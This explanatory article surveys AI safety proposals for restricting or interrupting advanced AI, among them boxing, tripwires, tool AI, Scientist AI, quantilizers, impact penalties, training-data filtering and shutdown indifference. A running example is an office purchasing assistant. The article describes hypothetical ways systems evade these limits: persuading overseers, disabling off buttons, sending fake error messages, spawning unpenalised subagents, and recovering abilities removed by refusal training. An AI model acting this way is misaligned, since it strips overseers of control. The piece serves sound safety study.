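# How proposals to restrict or interrupt advanced AI systems can fail

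## What it means to restrict or interrupt an AI system

Many proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, rely on limits. A limit either restricts what a system can or may do, or lets people halt the system while it runs. The withdrawal limit on a bank card is a restriction, and the emergency stop on a conveyor belt allows an interruption. Unlike the card or the belt, a system that can plan may find ways around its limits.

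Much of what can go wrong with limits on far more powerful AI systems can also go wrong with limits on a purchasing assistant, a program that orders supplies for an office. The program reads the stock list, compares suppliers, places orders and pays for them. The office restricts its spending to $500 a week, and the office manager can interrupt it with an off button on her screen.

### Some terms

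The assistant is an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. In an older sense, used by economists, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, and this sense shows why anyone would want to limit one. John Danaher, in a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a busy buyer who hires an agent to find a house and negotiate the price. The buyer cannot see how many houses the agent visited, and the agent wants the fee but will never have to live in the house.

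A tool AI answers, predicts or proposes, and leaves the action to a person. A price-comparison website is an everyday example. The purchasing assistant would be a tool if it only printed a shopping list and the manager placed the orders herself. But the distinction depends partly on her habits. If she approves every list without reading it, the assistant is very close to being an agent.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an idealised agent tries to make that number as high as it can on average. Suppose such an agent is ordering paper and assigns 10 to delivery on Monday, 6 to delivery on Friday and 0 to no delivery. One supplier delivers on Monday 70% of the time and otherwise not at all, for an average of 7. Another always delivers on Friday, for an average of 6, so the agent orders from the first. Real systems may not work like this, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting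 the shutdown problem*, points to recent philosophical challenges to the view that AI systems maximise goals.

During training, developers adjust a system using examples and feedback. During deployment, people use it for real work, which can involve situations that training did not include. It is disputed how much of what a system learns in training carries over to new situations. Thorstad criticises a formal model in which training places no constraint on behaviour in situations it did not include. He thinks a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, although he grants that performance in new situations is imperfect.

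### Restriction and interruption

A restriction is set in advance, so it works even when nobody is watching. The spending cap blocks a $600 order at three in the morning, for example, but it covers only the kinds of trouble that someone foresaw when setting it. Many proposals therefore combine restrictions with an off button, which lets a person who is watching stop the system when something unforeseen goes wrong.

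A system is interruptible if people can halt or override it without the system working against them. Corrigibility is a broader property, since a corrigible system tolerates correction, does not deceive its overseers, and preserves their means of correcting it. For example, an interruptible purchasing assistant stops when the manager presses the stop button. A corrigible one also tells her accurately what it has bought and helps get the button repaired if a software update breaks it.

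The shutdown problem, as researchers call it, is the task of designing an agent that shuts down when told to, does not try to influence whether it is told to, and is otherwise competent. The last requirement matters because an agent that does nothing is easy to shut down but not useful.

### Bostrom's four kinds of capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known classification of limits in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes two classes of methods for controlling a system that far exceeds people in practically every intellectual field. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, while capability control limits what it can do, through four kinds of method: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. Capability control is slightly broader than restriction in the sense above, because it includes tripwires, which end in a shutdown.

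Boxing confines a system so that it can affect the world only through a few channels. The box may be physical, with no robot arms and with a metal cage around the hardware to block radio signals, which a computer might produce merely by moving electrons around in its processor. In a summary for IEET, Danaher asks how many readers had thought of radio before someone pointed it out. Bostrom takes such surprises as a reason to expect other overlooked holes. The box may also be informational, with no internet connection and, in the extreme case, only a text terminal that answers yes or no. Somebody still has to read the answers, and a persuasive system might talk that person into letting it out. For the purchasing assistant, a box would be an order form that reaches only three listed suppliers.

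Incentive methods leave the system its abilities and arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals. In one version, the designers build a system whose final goal is to receive certain secret strings of numbers, which the operators hand out at a steady rate and destroy if the system tries to seize them. If the most the system can ever gain is 1, the first string brings 0.99, the second brings 99 per cent of the remaining 0.01, and so on. Bostrom supposes that cooperation keeps the risk of losing the next string below 1 per cent, while any disloyalty raises it to at least 2 per cent. If the lower risk applies to every string in turn, the system gains more than 0.99 on average by cooperating. By being disloyal it gains at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.98, on average, even if it is certain to secure all the later strings, so a system that maximises its average gain cooperates.

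The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the system can trust its operators. They may change their minds, fall ill or lose their jobs, and a system that takes this into account may do better by taking control of the supply. The operators must also be able to tell good results from bad ones, or they will reward the wrong results.

Stunting means limiting a system to slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Bostrom argues that a system stunted too little may work out how to make itself more capable, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software that doesn't solve anyone's problem. Narrow data may also reveal more than they seem to. A clever system could use a collection of facts about peptide chemistry to infer something about the instruments and the society that produced it, much as the purchasing assistant could use an office's order history to infer when the staff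 go on holiday and roughly how much money the firm has.

A tripwire is a test or monitor whose alarm is supposed to make the developer stop. It may check the system's behaviour (an attempt to escape confinement), ability (a sudden gain in some skill) or content (a change in how the system represents its own goals). Developers can also add bait, such as a fake network socket that leads only to a shutdown switch, which would reveal a system that tries to reach the internet. Bostrom doubts that any tripwire would hold a full superintelligence. He also worries that impatient developers might switch the system back on after an alarm, or make a token change so that the alarm doesn't go off next time. They would then have gained no safety, even if the tripwire had worked well.

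Bostrom concludes that these methods supplement rather than replace alignment, the work of giving a system goals that match what people want. He sees them as stopgaps, useful mainly during development. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give the main reason in *Why We Need Friendly AI*: confinement sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and nobody should be confident that the human side will win. They still recommend confinement as an "extra precaution" while developers build a safe system.

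That reasoning is strongest for a system that outthinks everyone who built or guards it, and carries less weight against limits on a merely competent one. Even for very capable systems, the verdict may be too harsh. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 13*, notes for a reading group on the book, compares capability control to a slowdown in AI research, which helps for a while but solves nothing by itself. But she allows that a controlled system might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owners' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

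### Setting rivals aside

One argument against limits is that other people may build systems without them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn that if one team builds a very capable system and confines it, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious, and governments that see the advantage may race to gain it. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* raise the same worry that someone else's unconstrained system could overtake a controlled one.

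These are coordination problems, failures that arise because each party keeps a limit only if its rivals do. The office would have one if competing firms dropped their caps and bought up all the cheap paper. Coordination problems are serious, but people can blame competition for almost any limit that gives way and overlook other causes. To examine those other causes, suppose that every company and state able to build the system has accepted the same limit, and that none of them fears another will pull ahead.

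The supposition still allows for developers who act badly. It excludes cases where a company drops a limit because a rival has dropped one, but not cases where the company does so because customers complain or because the alarm keeps delaying a project that staff want to finish. Those motives would exist even if there were only one developer in the world.

### What a limit needs in order to work

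With rivals out of the way, five conditions remain.

1. The system does not defeat the limit. An assistant whose only goal is a full store cupboard might persuade the manager to raise the cap, or delay the message that the off button sends. Most goals arguably give a system some reason to avoid shutdown, since a halted assistant fills no cupboards.

2. The boundary is well drawn, meaning the line between what the system may do and what it may not, as people have actually specified and enforced it. If the software checks each order against $500 instead of checking the week's total, ten orders of $499 all pass. If it counts only payments, the assistant can sign a two-year lease on a photocopier and pay nothing this week. The assistant breaks no rule in either case, and a perfectly obedient system would have the same trouble.

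3. The developer builds the limit and keeps it. Limits often carry what researchers call a safety tax, the performance given up in exchange for a safety property. An assistant that stops at $500 will sometimes leave the office without toner, and the firm that sells it will hear about this. It may ship the next version with the cap at $5,000, or with the cap off unless the customer looks for the setting.

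4. The limit survives use. Staff who find the cap tiresome may give the assistant a colleague's card, or connect it to a second program that has no cap. Users can also undo a restriction without touching the software, as the manager does when she approves lists unread. Bostrom makes a similar point about systems that only answer questions: their users can ask for step-by-step instructions and then carry them out.

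5. Someone stops the system in time. An off button does nothing until a person notices the trouble, has the authority to press, and is willing to bear the cost of a false alarm. The assistant might place four hundred orders in the minute before the manager looks up. Pressing the button then prevents the next order and leaves her with the four hundred.

These conditions do not matter equally for every limit. A cap that enforces itself does not need a person ready to intervene, and an off button can make up for a badly designed cap. If a safeguard depended on all five conditions, and each held nine times in ten independently of the others, it would work only about 59 per cent of the time. Several safeguards together would do better, as long as they did not all fail for the same reason.

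### The main positions

People who work on these questions disagree about which conditions are hard to meet, and therefore about what to build. Some would build systems that do less, such as tools instead of agents, so that there is less to stop.

Other proposals allow capable agents but design them to accept being stopped, either because stopping makes no difference to their goals or because they treat it as information about what people want.

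A third approach relies on an external switch, which can stop a system without its cooperation. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, the science writer Brian Clegg wrote that people could pull the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

Bostrom himself regards every such limit as temporary, a way to gain time for alignment.

The remaining view is that the danger is overstated. Thorstad argues that existing arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that people could shut down before a catastrophe. Thorstad also argues that some proposed remedies already greatly reduce performance.

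## The case for systems that can do less

Restriction appeals mainly because it does not depend on giving a system the right goals. If the purchasing assistant has no means of signing a lease, it won't sign a ruinous one, whatever it learned to pursue in training. The people who have made this case most fully still want systems powerful enough to speed up medical research or design spacecraft, but they differ over which ingredient to leave out.

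### Leaving the action to people

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI systems that recommend plans but don't carry them out. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to consist of agents. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ask for another route or ignore them all, and the software has no incentive to mislead her. A forum user reposted the argument as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

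In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool reports it along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. Programmers can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report wherever they can separate calculating from acting, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this.

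The claim about safety depends on what the program aims to increase. An agent whose goal is a full store cupboard is more likely to succeed if the manager approves its order, so it could benefit from misleading her. A tool calculates and displays a score, and has no instruction to maximize anything in the world. It may misread a question and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately. He also distinguished his tool from a boxed system, which may have dangerous goals.

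A tool could still do a great deal of useful work. Karnofsky thought one might help so much with building safe agents that it would make earlier work on the problem moot. Researchers could examine its reasoning and test a proposed utility function before putting that function into a system that acts. Programmers could even use a tool to improve itself for a set number of rounds, and the result would be another tool.

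Even an honestly reported plan can be harmful. One commenter on the repost imagined a program that looks for a way to achieve peace on earth and asks its user to press Enter. Two years later, only crickets are left alive. Karnofsky's tool is supposed to describe intermediate outcomes, which would warn the user, but a readable summary of a plan with ten thousand steps has to leave out most of the steps.

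Another commenter pointed out that "predict" is ambiguous. The program could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if it displays that action on the screen. If it scores the effects of the display, the score includes its influence on the reader, so it again has an incentive to manipulate her.

Karnofsky later saw a greater risk that tools would prove infeasible, though he still saw some potential in them. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, revised his view of the risks from advanced AI, and he gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He thought that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to get the transparent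 reasoning he had counted on. The loss of transparency also weakens the argument that tools are safe, since a user who cannot follow a tool's reasoning has only its summary to go on.

### Dividing the work among services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) would replace the all-purpose, self-improving agent with a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One of these services develops new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a single general agent could.

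Translation is Drexler's main example. A translation system takes in a text, returns a text, and is then finished. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would make it better at the job, but it doesn't need to plan for next week. Drexler argues that aims such as self-preservation and acquiring resources come from goals that extend into the indefinite future. A system built for a short task need not have such aims, however much it knows.

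He thinks strong optimisation even helps, because developers who select for efficiency as well as quality will trim away computation that doesn't contribute to the task. The optimised parts of an AI development system, he writes, will therefore have no spare capacity for thinking about world domination.

Drexler also separates development from use. A translator in use by customers does not rewrite itself, so its developers can test one stable version at length before they release it. They can control each component's size, what information it receives, and what it remembers from one job to the next. They can also have several independently built systems check the same proposal, which works better if the systems don't share the same training and objectives.

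His treatment of advice answers the worry about prediction in Karnofsky's tool. Developers can score an adviser on the results of an action if the client takes it, without scoring whether the client does. A purchasing adviser would then get credit for correctly working out that switching suppliers saves $40 a month, but not for getting the manager to switch.

The argument is strongest for jobs with a natural end, such as translating a letter. It is weaker for open-ended jobs, such as keeping an office supplied at a profit for ten years, and Drexler says that agents with open-ended goals like making money present particularly difficult problems. He also grants that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody designed, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He mainly argues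 that people who already have the services would have little incentive to build the risky agent as well, provided that the services satisfy the demand for agents.

### Predicting without a stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no agency and consists of two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

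Proponents of Scientist AI trace much of the danger to how developers now train AI systems. A system that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. A system trained on rewards may learn that it can collect the most reward by taking control of whatever provides it. A Scientist AI would learn to explain why people lie or cling to power without learning to do the same, much as a criminologist can study fraud without committing it.

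Bengio and colleagues see three uses for the Scientist AI. It could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, help researchers build more capable systems safely, and act as a guardrail for agents, which would let people keep some of the benefits of agents. Whenever an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the surrounding software would block the action if the risk was too high.

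Even a predictor without goals can change the world through its predictions. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, some of her supporters may stay at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no influence. This removes the self-fulfilling part of the forecast but makes it somewhat less accurate about the real world, where people will read it.

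Progress since then has been theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that a system of this kind would be safe. The proposed design has three stages.

1. Software rewrites the training data so that claims appear as claims. An email in which a supplier boasts of the cheapest toner in town becomes a record that this supplier said so on a certain date. The system then has to explain why the supplier said it, and does not learn to boast.

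2. The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a starting set of beliefs and these data. Nothing that happens after an answer goes out feeds back into training. The predictor therefore never gets a reward for an answer that had convenient effects.

3. When someone uses the system, the surrounding code compares the predicted risk of acting or answering with the risk of withholding the action or answer. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If acting raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3 in natural logarithms. A threshold of 1 would block the action, while a threshold of 3 would let it through.

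Part of the argument for safety is that a catastrophe could get past the guardrail only if a predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a simplified example, suppose this took wrong answers to 20 particular questions, and a flawed predictor got each one wrong independently one time in ten. It would get all 20 wrong once in 10²⁰ attempts. Instead of such strict independence, the actual theorem assumes that dangerous patterns are rare among the predictors that training could start from, and that training steers towards them only by accident. On those assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

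Errors can also be correlated without any intent behind them. If the data contain nothing about some hazard, the predictor may underestimate the risk in every question that touches on it. The guarantee does not cover unintended errors caused by a lack of data or computing power, or people's misuse of a sound predictor. It defines safety relative to what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the data, which may be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues also state what rewriting the data must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for doing it.

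*AI Safety* (2026) makes the Scientist AI one part of a larger system. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. Independent verification and operational controls provide checks that a forecast alone cannot.

### Allowing two properties out of three

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would allow AI systems to have high autonomy, high generality or high intelligence, but not all three at once. A self-driving car can have autonomy and skill, but it only drives. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can far outperform any biochemist at that task, but it does nothing until someone gives it a protein. A chatbot can answer questions on any subject, as long as a person decides what to do with its answers.

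The reasoning is that a system with all three properties could take over whole human roles and also plan and act against the people it had replaced. If a system lacks one of the properties, people have to supply it, which keeps them involved and gives them some control over the system. Most of the hoped-for benefits would remain, since drug discovery needs little autonomy and a warehouse robot needs little generality.

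Aguirre would back this up with legal liability, strictest for systems that combine the three properties, and with caps on computation. He suggests at most 10²⁷ operations to train a system and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. Inspectors can count operations more easily than they can measure autonomy. But better algorithms make systems more capable with the same number of operations, so a cap that is safe one year may be too high a few years later, even if every developer respects it.

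### Choosing at random among good actions

Some useful systems have to act, and researchers have looked for ways to restrain them without listing every forbidden action. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposes limiting how hard a system searches for the best action. A system that maximises a score picks the highest-scoring action available, and a badly written score does the most damage when the system chooses this way. If the purchasing assistant's score counts supplies received per dollar spent, ordering on a stolen card would score very highly.

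A quantilizer works as follows.

1. Its designers choose a baseline, meaning a set of actions with a probability for each, that they trust to be reasonably safe. The baseline might be the orders that the office manager would place, with their usual frequencies.
2. The system ranks these actions by how well it expects them to score.
3. It keeps the best fraction *q*, measured by probability. With *q* = 0.01, it keeps the best 1% of what the manager might do.
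4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the baseline probabilities.

With *q* = 1, the system copies the manager. As *q* shrinks, it comes closer to maximising the score over everything she might conceivably do.

The procedure gives a guarantee that needs very little knowledge of what could go wrong. If the baseline takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *p*(*a*)/*q*, because discarding the other actions and rescaling cannot multiply a probability by more than 1/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the cost of each action, where no cost is negative. Adding up over all actions gives

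expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ *c*(*a*) × *p*(*a*)/*q* = (1/*q*) × expected cost of the baseline.

This holds even if nobody lists the possible harms. It covers the stolen card even if no designer thought of stolen cards, as long as the manager herself would almost never use one.

If the baseline leads to a catastrophe once in a million decisions and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, its risk could reach about 10%, compared with about 0.1% for the baseline. The quantilizer reaches these limits only if every catastrophic action falls within the top 1%, as they will if they are shortcuts that score well.

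A disaster that takes several steps can exceed the limit on risk for a single decision. Suppose it requires three particular choices in a row, and the manager makes each independently one time in a hundred, so she causes the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might make each choice with certainty, if each ranks highest at its step, and would then cause the disaster every time. Applying the method once to whole plans, instead of to each step, lowers the limit to 1 in 10,000. The system can then choose only from the best 1% of the manager's whole plans, so its work will be less impressive.

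The method also needs a baseline that sometimes succeeds at the task. People often place good orders, but they rarely find a new drug by guessing. If one baseline attempt in a billion would succeed, *q* has to be around one in a billion before success becomes likely, and the guarantee then puts no limit on the probability of a catastrophe whose baseline rate is one in a million. Developers who want better results have a reason to lower *q*.

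### Subtracting a penalty for impact

Another approach lets a system look for good actions but lowers the score of those that change a lot. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by what the agent could achieve afterwards. The designers pick a set of auxiliary goals, which have nothing to do with the task. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could do after taking an action and how well it could do after waiting for one step. The larger the differences, the larger the penalty:

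adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, wait)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, wait)

Here *R* is the ordinary reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it pursued that goal from then on. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets how heavily impact counts.

Suppose the purchasing assistant can place an ordinary order for a reward of 5 or sign an exclusive two-year contract for a reward of 7. After waiting, it could achieve 10 on each of two auxiliary goals, or 20 in total. The ordinary order would change these figures to 9.5 and 10, a total difference of 0.5, which is 0.025 when divided by 20. The contract would change them to 4 and 14, a total difference of 10, which is 0.5 when divided by 20. With λ = 10, the order is worth 4.75 and the contract 2, so the assistant places the order. With λ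 = 1, the order is worth 4.975 and the contract 6.5, so it signs the contract.

The formula counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that greatly increases what it can achieve is gaining power. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could have achieved more by disabling its own off switch, but with the penalty it left the switch alone. In another, it avoided pushing a box into a corner where the box would be stuck. The auxiliary goals were random, so the designers did not have to specify which side effects they minded. Grid worlds are very simple, however, and an agent in a real office would estimate its future abilities far less reliably.

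There are several known objections to penalizing large changes. Waiting is a poor baseline when it does harm, as it does for a system steering a car. The penalty also discourages large improvements, so it might keep a medical system from pursuing a cure. Because the formula compares each action with a single pause, an agent may be able to make a large change through many small ones.

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures*, found a more troubling loophole. An agent can build a second agent that carries out the task without any penalty, then limit itself so that its own abilities look much as they would have if it had waited. The measured impact stays low while the second agent acts without restriction. Designers could try to count the second agent's abilities too, but they would first need a reliable way to recognise one. Even with a perfect measure, developers would still have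 to choose the penalty weight λ, and complaints that the product is too cautious would push them to lower it.

### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Restraining a system's actions does little good if the danger lies in what it tells people. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should set hard limits on some abilities regardless of context. Alignment depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Under a hard limit, the system would not give anyone detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal, however good the reason sounded. Siddiqui and colleagues sort the methods for limiting abilities into three layers.

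The data layer controls what a model learns from. Developers can filter out dangerous documents, select only suitable ones or generate new ones. Filtering has to catch almost every document that teaches the unwanted ability, and it is hard to know which ones do. If the ability turns up anyway, the developers have to change the data and train again, which is expensive.

Interventions at the learning layer change the model itself. Developers can train it to refuse certain requests, or try to make it forget things it has learned. Refusal training mostly hides an ability without removing it, so a modest amount of further training can bring it back. Attempts to make a model forget have often left traces that allowed the knowledge to return. Current tests are poor at telling a hidden ability from an absent one, because in ordinary use the model fails to answer in either case.

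The system layer surrounds the finished model with filters, monitors and permissions. Some of these can give firm guarantees. For example, software can label each piece of information by how trustworthy it is, track which pieces influenced an output, and refuse access to a bank account if an untrusted web page influenced that output. The guarantee depends on accurate labels, and the tracking can take more computation than producing the answer. Anyone who can download and run the model can also remove this layer.

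In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of the data layer, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). For some of the models, they first removed training text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and a trained classifier then decided which of these to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

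The filtered models did about as well as guessing on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the models substantially resisted. Safeguards added after training have often failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of those in the comparison.

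This is unusually good evidence for a restriction because it comes from an attempt to break one. But the models were fairly small, and test questions are only a rough measure of the ability to make a weapon. Larger models may also be better at inferring what the filter removed. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model might reassemble dangerous knowledge from harmless facts. Much of the relevant biology has to stay in the data because vaccine researchers need it too.

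O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it was put into the prompt. A model with a search engine could therefore recover much of what the filter had taken out. A company that runs the model on its own computers can screen the search results, but once people can download the model, they decide what goes into the prompt. Someone who already has the right documents needs the model less, but it may still explain them to him.

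## The case for systems that are indifferent to being stopped

When restrictions fail, people may have to stop a system that has some reason to resist. Some proposals are meant to remove that reason. If a system values shutting down exactly as much as continuing, or doesn't rank the two at all, it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. Such a design doesn't require the system to share people's goals or trust their judgment, so it could serve as a fallback when alignment has failed.

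### What a solution has to achieve

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate correction, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair or at least report broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even if it changes itself. Any agents it builds must also be corrigible.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and is otherwise competent. These ask for less than the four conditions, because an agent could meet them while lying about matters unrelated to the button or resisting changes to its goals. But they also require competence, which the four conditions don't mention, and rule out an agent that tries to bring about its own shutdown.

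Soares and colleagues add both of those requirements when they turn from corrigibility in general to the shutdown button. An agent that gains from a shutdown but can't reach the button might do harm on purpose until somebody presses it. Thorstad leaves out the rule against causing a shutdown. He considers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, and he doesn't assume it would be bad for the agent to encourage people to stop it in those cases.

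Soares and colleagues think that penalizing an agent for tampering leaves its motive to tamper in place. The agent would look for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of tampering doesn't cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. A better design would never give the agent an incentive to tamper.

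### Paying the agent for the interruption

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The threat doesn't make the AI behave, since the AI can try to take control of the explosives or the guard. An AI indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to try.

Soares and colleagues study a version of this idea in three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has an ordinary utility function *N*, which applies if nobody presses, and a second function *S*, which favours shutting down and applies if somebody does. After a press, the agent also receives a compensation that depends on its first action *a*:

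compensation(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

E is the average value the agent expects. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the purchasing assistant and shutting down is worth 2. If the manager presses the button half the time, an assistant without compensation expects 6. Sending a fake error message that keeps her from pressing would use up 1 but leave the assistant with 9, so it does better by sending one. The compensation for a shutdown is 10 − 2 = 8, which makes shutting down worth 10 as well. The fake message would then reduce what the assistant gets from 10 to 9, so it doesn't send one.

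The compensating reward for shutting down has to be exactly right. With a reward of 13, shutting down would be worth 15 and the assistant would try to get the button pressed. The right amount also changes with circumstances. If a new discount raises the value of carrying on to 30, a reward of 8 leaves shutdown worth only 10, and the assistant again has a motive to avoid it. A longer-running agent therefore needs a separate calculation for each possible history.

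Within the model, the formula does much of what it should. Once someone presses the button, the compensation no longer depends on what the agent does, so the agent can gain only by shutting down, which is what *S* rewards. Until then, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press the button.

That certainty causes a problem. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It won't give up any value to make the machinery respond to the off button. The purchasing assistant might likewise write an ordering program for a warehouse. Making the program obey the off button takes a little time, which lowers the value of carrying on from 10 to 9.9. Without this feature, the program would keep ordering after a shutdown, which scores −50 under *S*. But the compensation then rises to 60, so shutdown is still worth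 10. With the feature, carrying on and shutting down are both worth 9.9. The assistant therefore leaves the feature out, however small the saving and however bad the result of a failed shutdown.

An agent can be indifferent both to whether its shutdown button is pressed and to whether the button works. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, therefore requires that the AI want to preserve the switch, as well as not wanting to prevent or cause its use. *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts the system as shut down only when any subagents have stopped too. If an assistant obeys but its subagents keep running, the system has not shut down.

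The conflict is hard to remove, because an agent that behaves exactly as if nobody will press the button cannot also prepare for a press. Designers also can't just tell it to preserve the button above all else, since it might then waste enormous resources on repeatedly checking that it could shut down. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

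A stranger failure can arise when an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent expects 5 if it just watches, but it could build a small arm that presses its off button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent expects 10 without a press. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if doing so could change how the coin lands. An agent that cannot reach its button might plan to do something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people press the button.

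Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second failure, but they are less hopeful about the first. They also point out that *S* is hard to write. For example, it is unclear whether an agent with a half-finished building should drop its tools at once, perhaps endangering people nearby, or spend days taking the building down.

### Learning as if nobody interrupts

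Developers don't usually write down a utility function for a system that learns its behaviour, so it is unclear where they would add the compensation. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines how interruptions affect what such a system learns. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the research institute MIRI, describes the worry that a system may eventually learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the red button, if being interrupted leaves it with less reward than it expected.

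Whether it learns this depends on a detail of the training method. Many systems trained on rewards keep an estimate, called *Q*, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After every action, they move the estimate towards a target. Two standard methods use slightly different targets:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest *Q* among the actions available next
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the *Q* of the action actually taken next

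Here γ discounts later rewards, and a short example can leave it out. Suppose the purchasing assistant can buy from a local shop, which is always worth 7, or approach a wholesaler. Closing the wholesale deal is worth 10, but half the time the manager steps in and makes the assistant withdraw, which is worth 2.

Under Sarsa, the estimate for approaching the wholesaler reflects what happened next, including the withdrawals. It settles at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is less than the shop's 7, so the assistant learns to go to the shop, where nobody interrupts it. Under Q-learning, the estimate is 10, because closing the deal is the best action available at the next step, even when the manager forces a different one. The assistant keeps approaching the wholesaler and the manager keeps stepping in. If the assistant could disable her override, and doing so reduced its reward by 1, closing the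 deal that way would be worth 9. The Sarsa assistant would choose this over the shop, but the Q-learning assistant would not, because its estimate for approaching the wholesaler with the override in place is already 10.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified version updates its estimate with an action the system would have chosen itself, instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

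The result depends on how the interruption is recorded in the training data. In the example, it is recorded as the assistant withdrawing, an action it could have chosen. If it were recorded as a failed attempt to close the deal, Q-learning would also estimate that wholesale deals fail half the time.

The proof makes further assumptions, most of which come from the standard proof that Q-learning works at all.

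- There are finitely many situations, and the system can tell them apart.
- It can get from any situation to any other.
- It keeps trying every action in every situation, and interruptions leave it enough chances to do so.
- Rewards stay within fixed bounds, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

These assumptions don't fit an office very well. A firm can't go bankrupt repeatedly so that its software can learn the value of that outcome, and if the assistant permanently destroys a button, that violates the second assumption.

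The guarantee also concerns only the long run. *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, a notebook that its author has since labelled outdated, points out that interruptions can still influence a safely interruptible system. Its behaviour only has to converge on that of an optimal system that nobody interrupts. An assistant could avoid the manager for a month before its behaviour converges.

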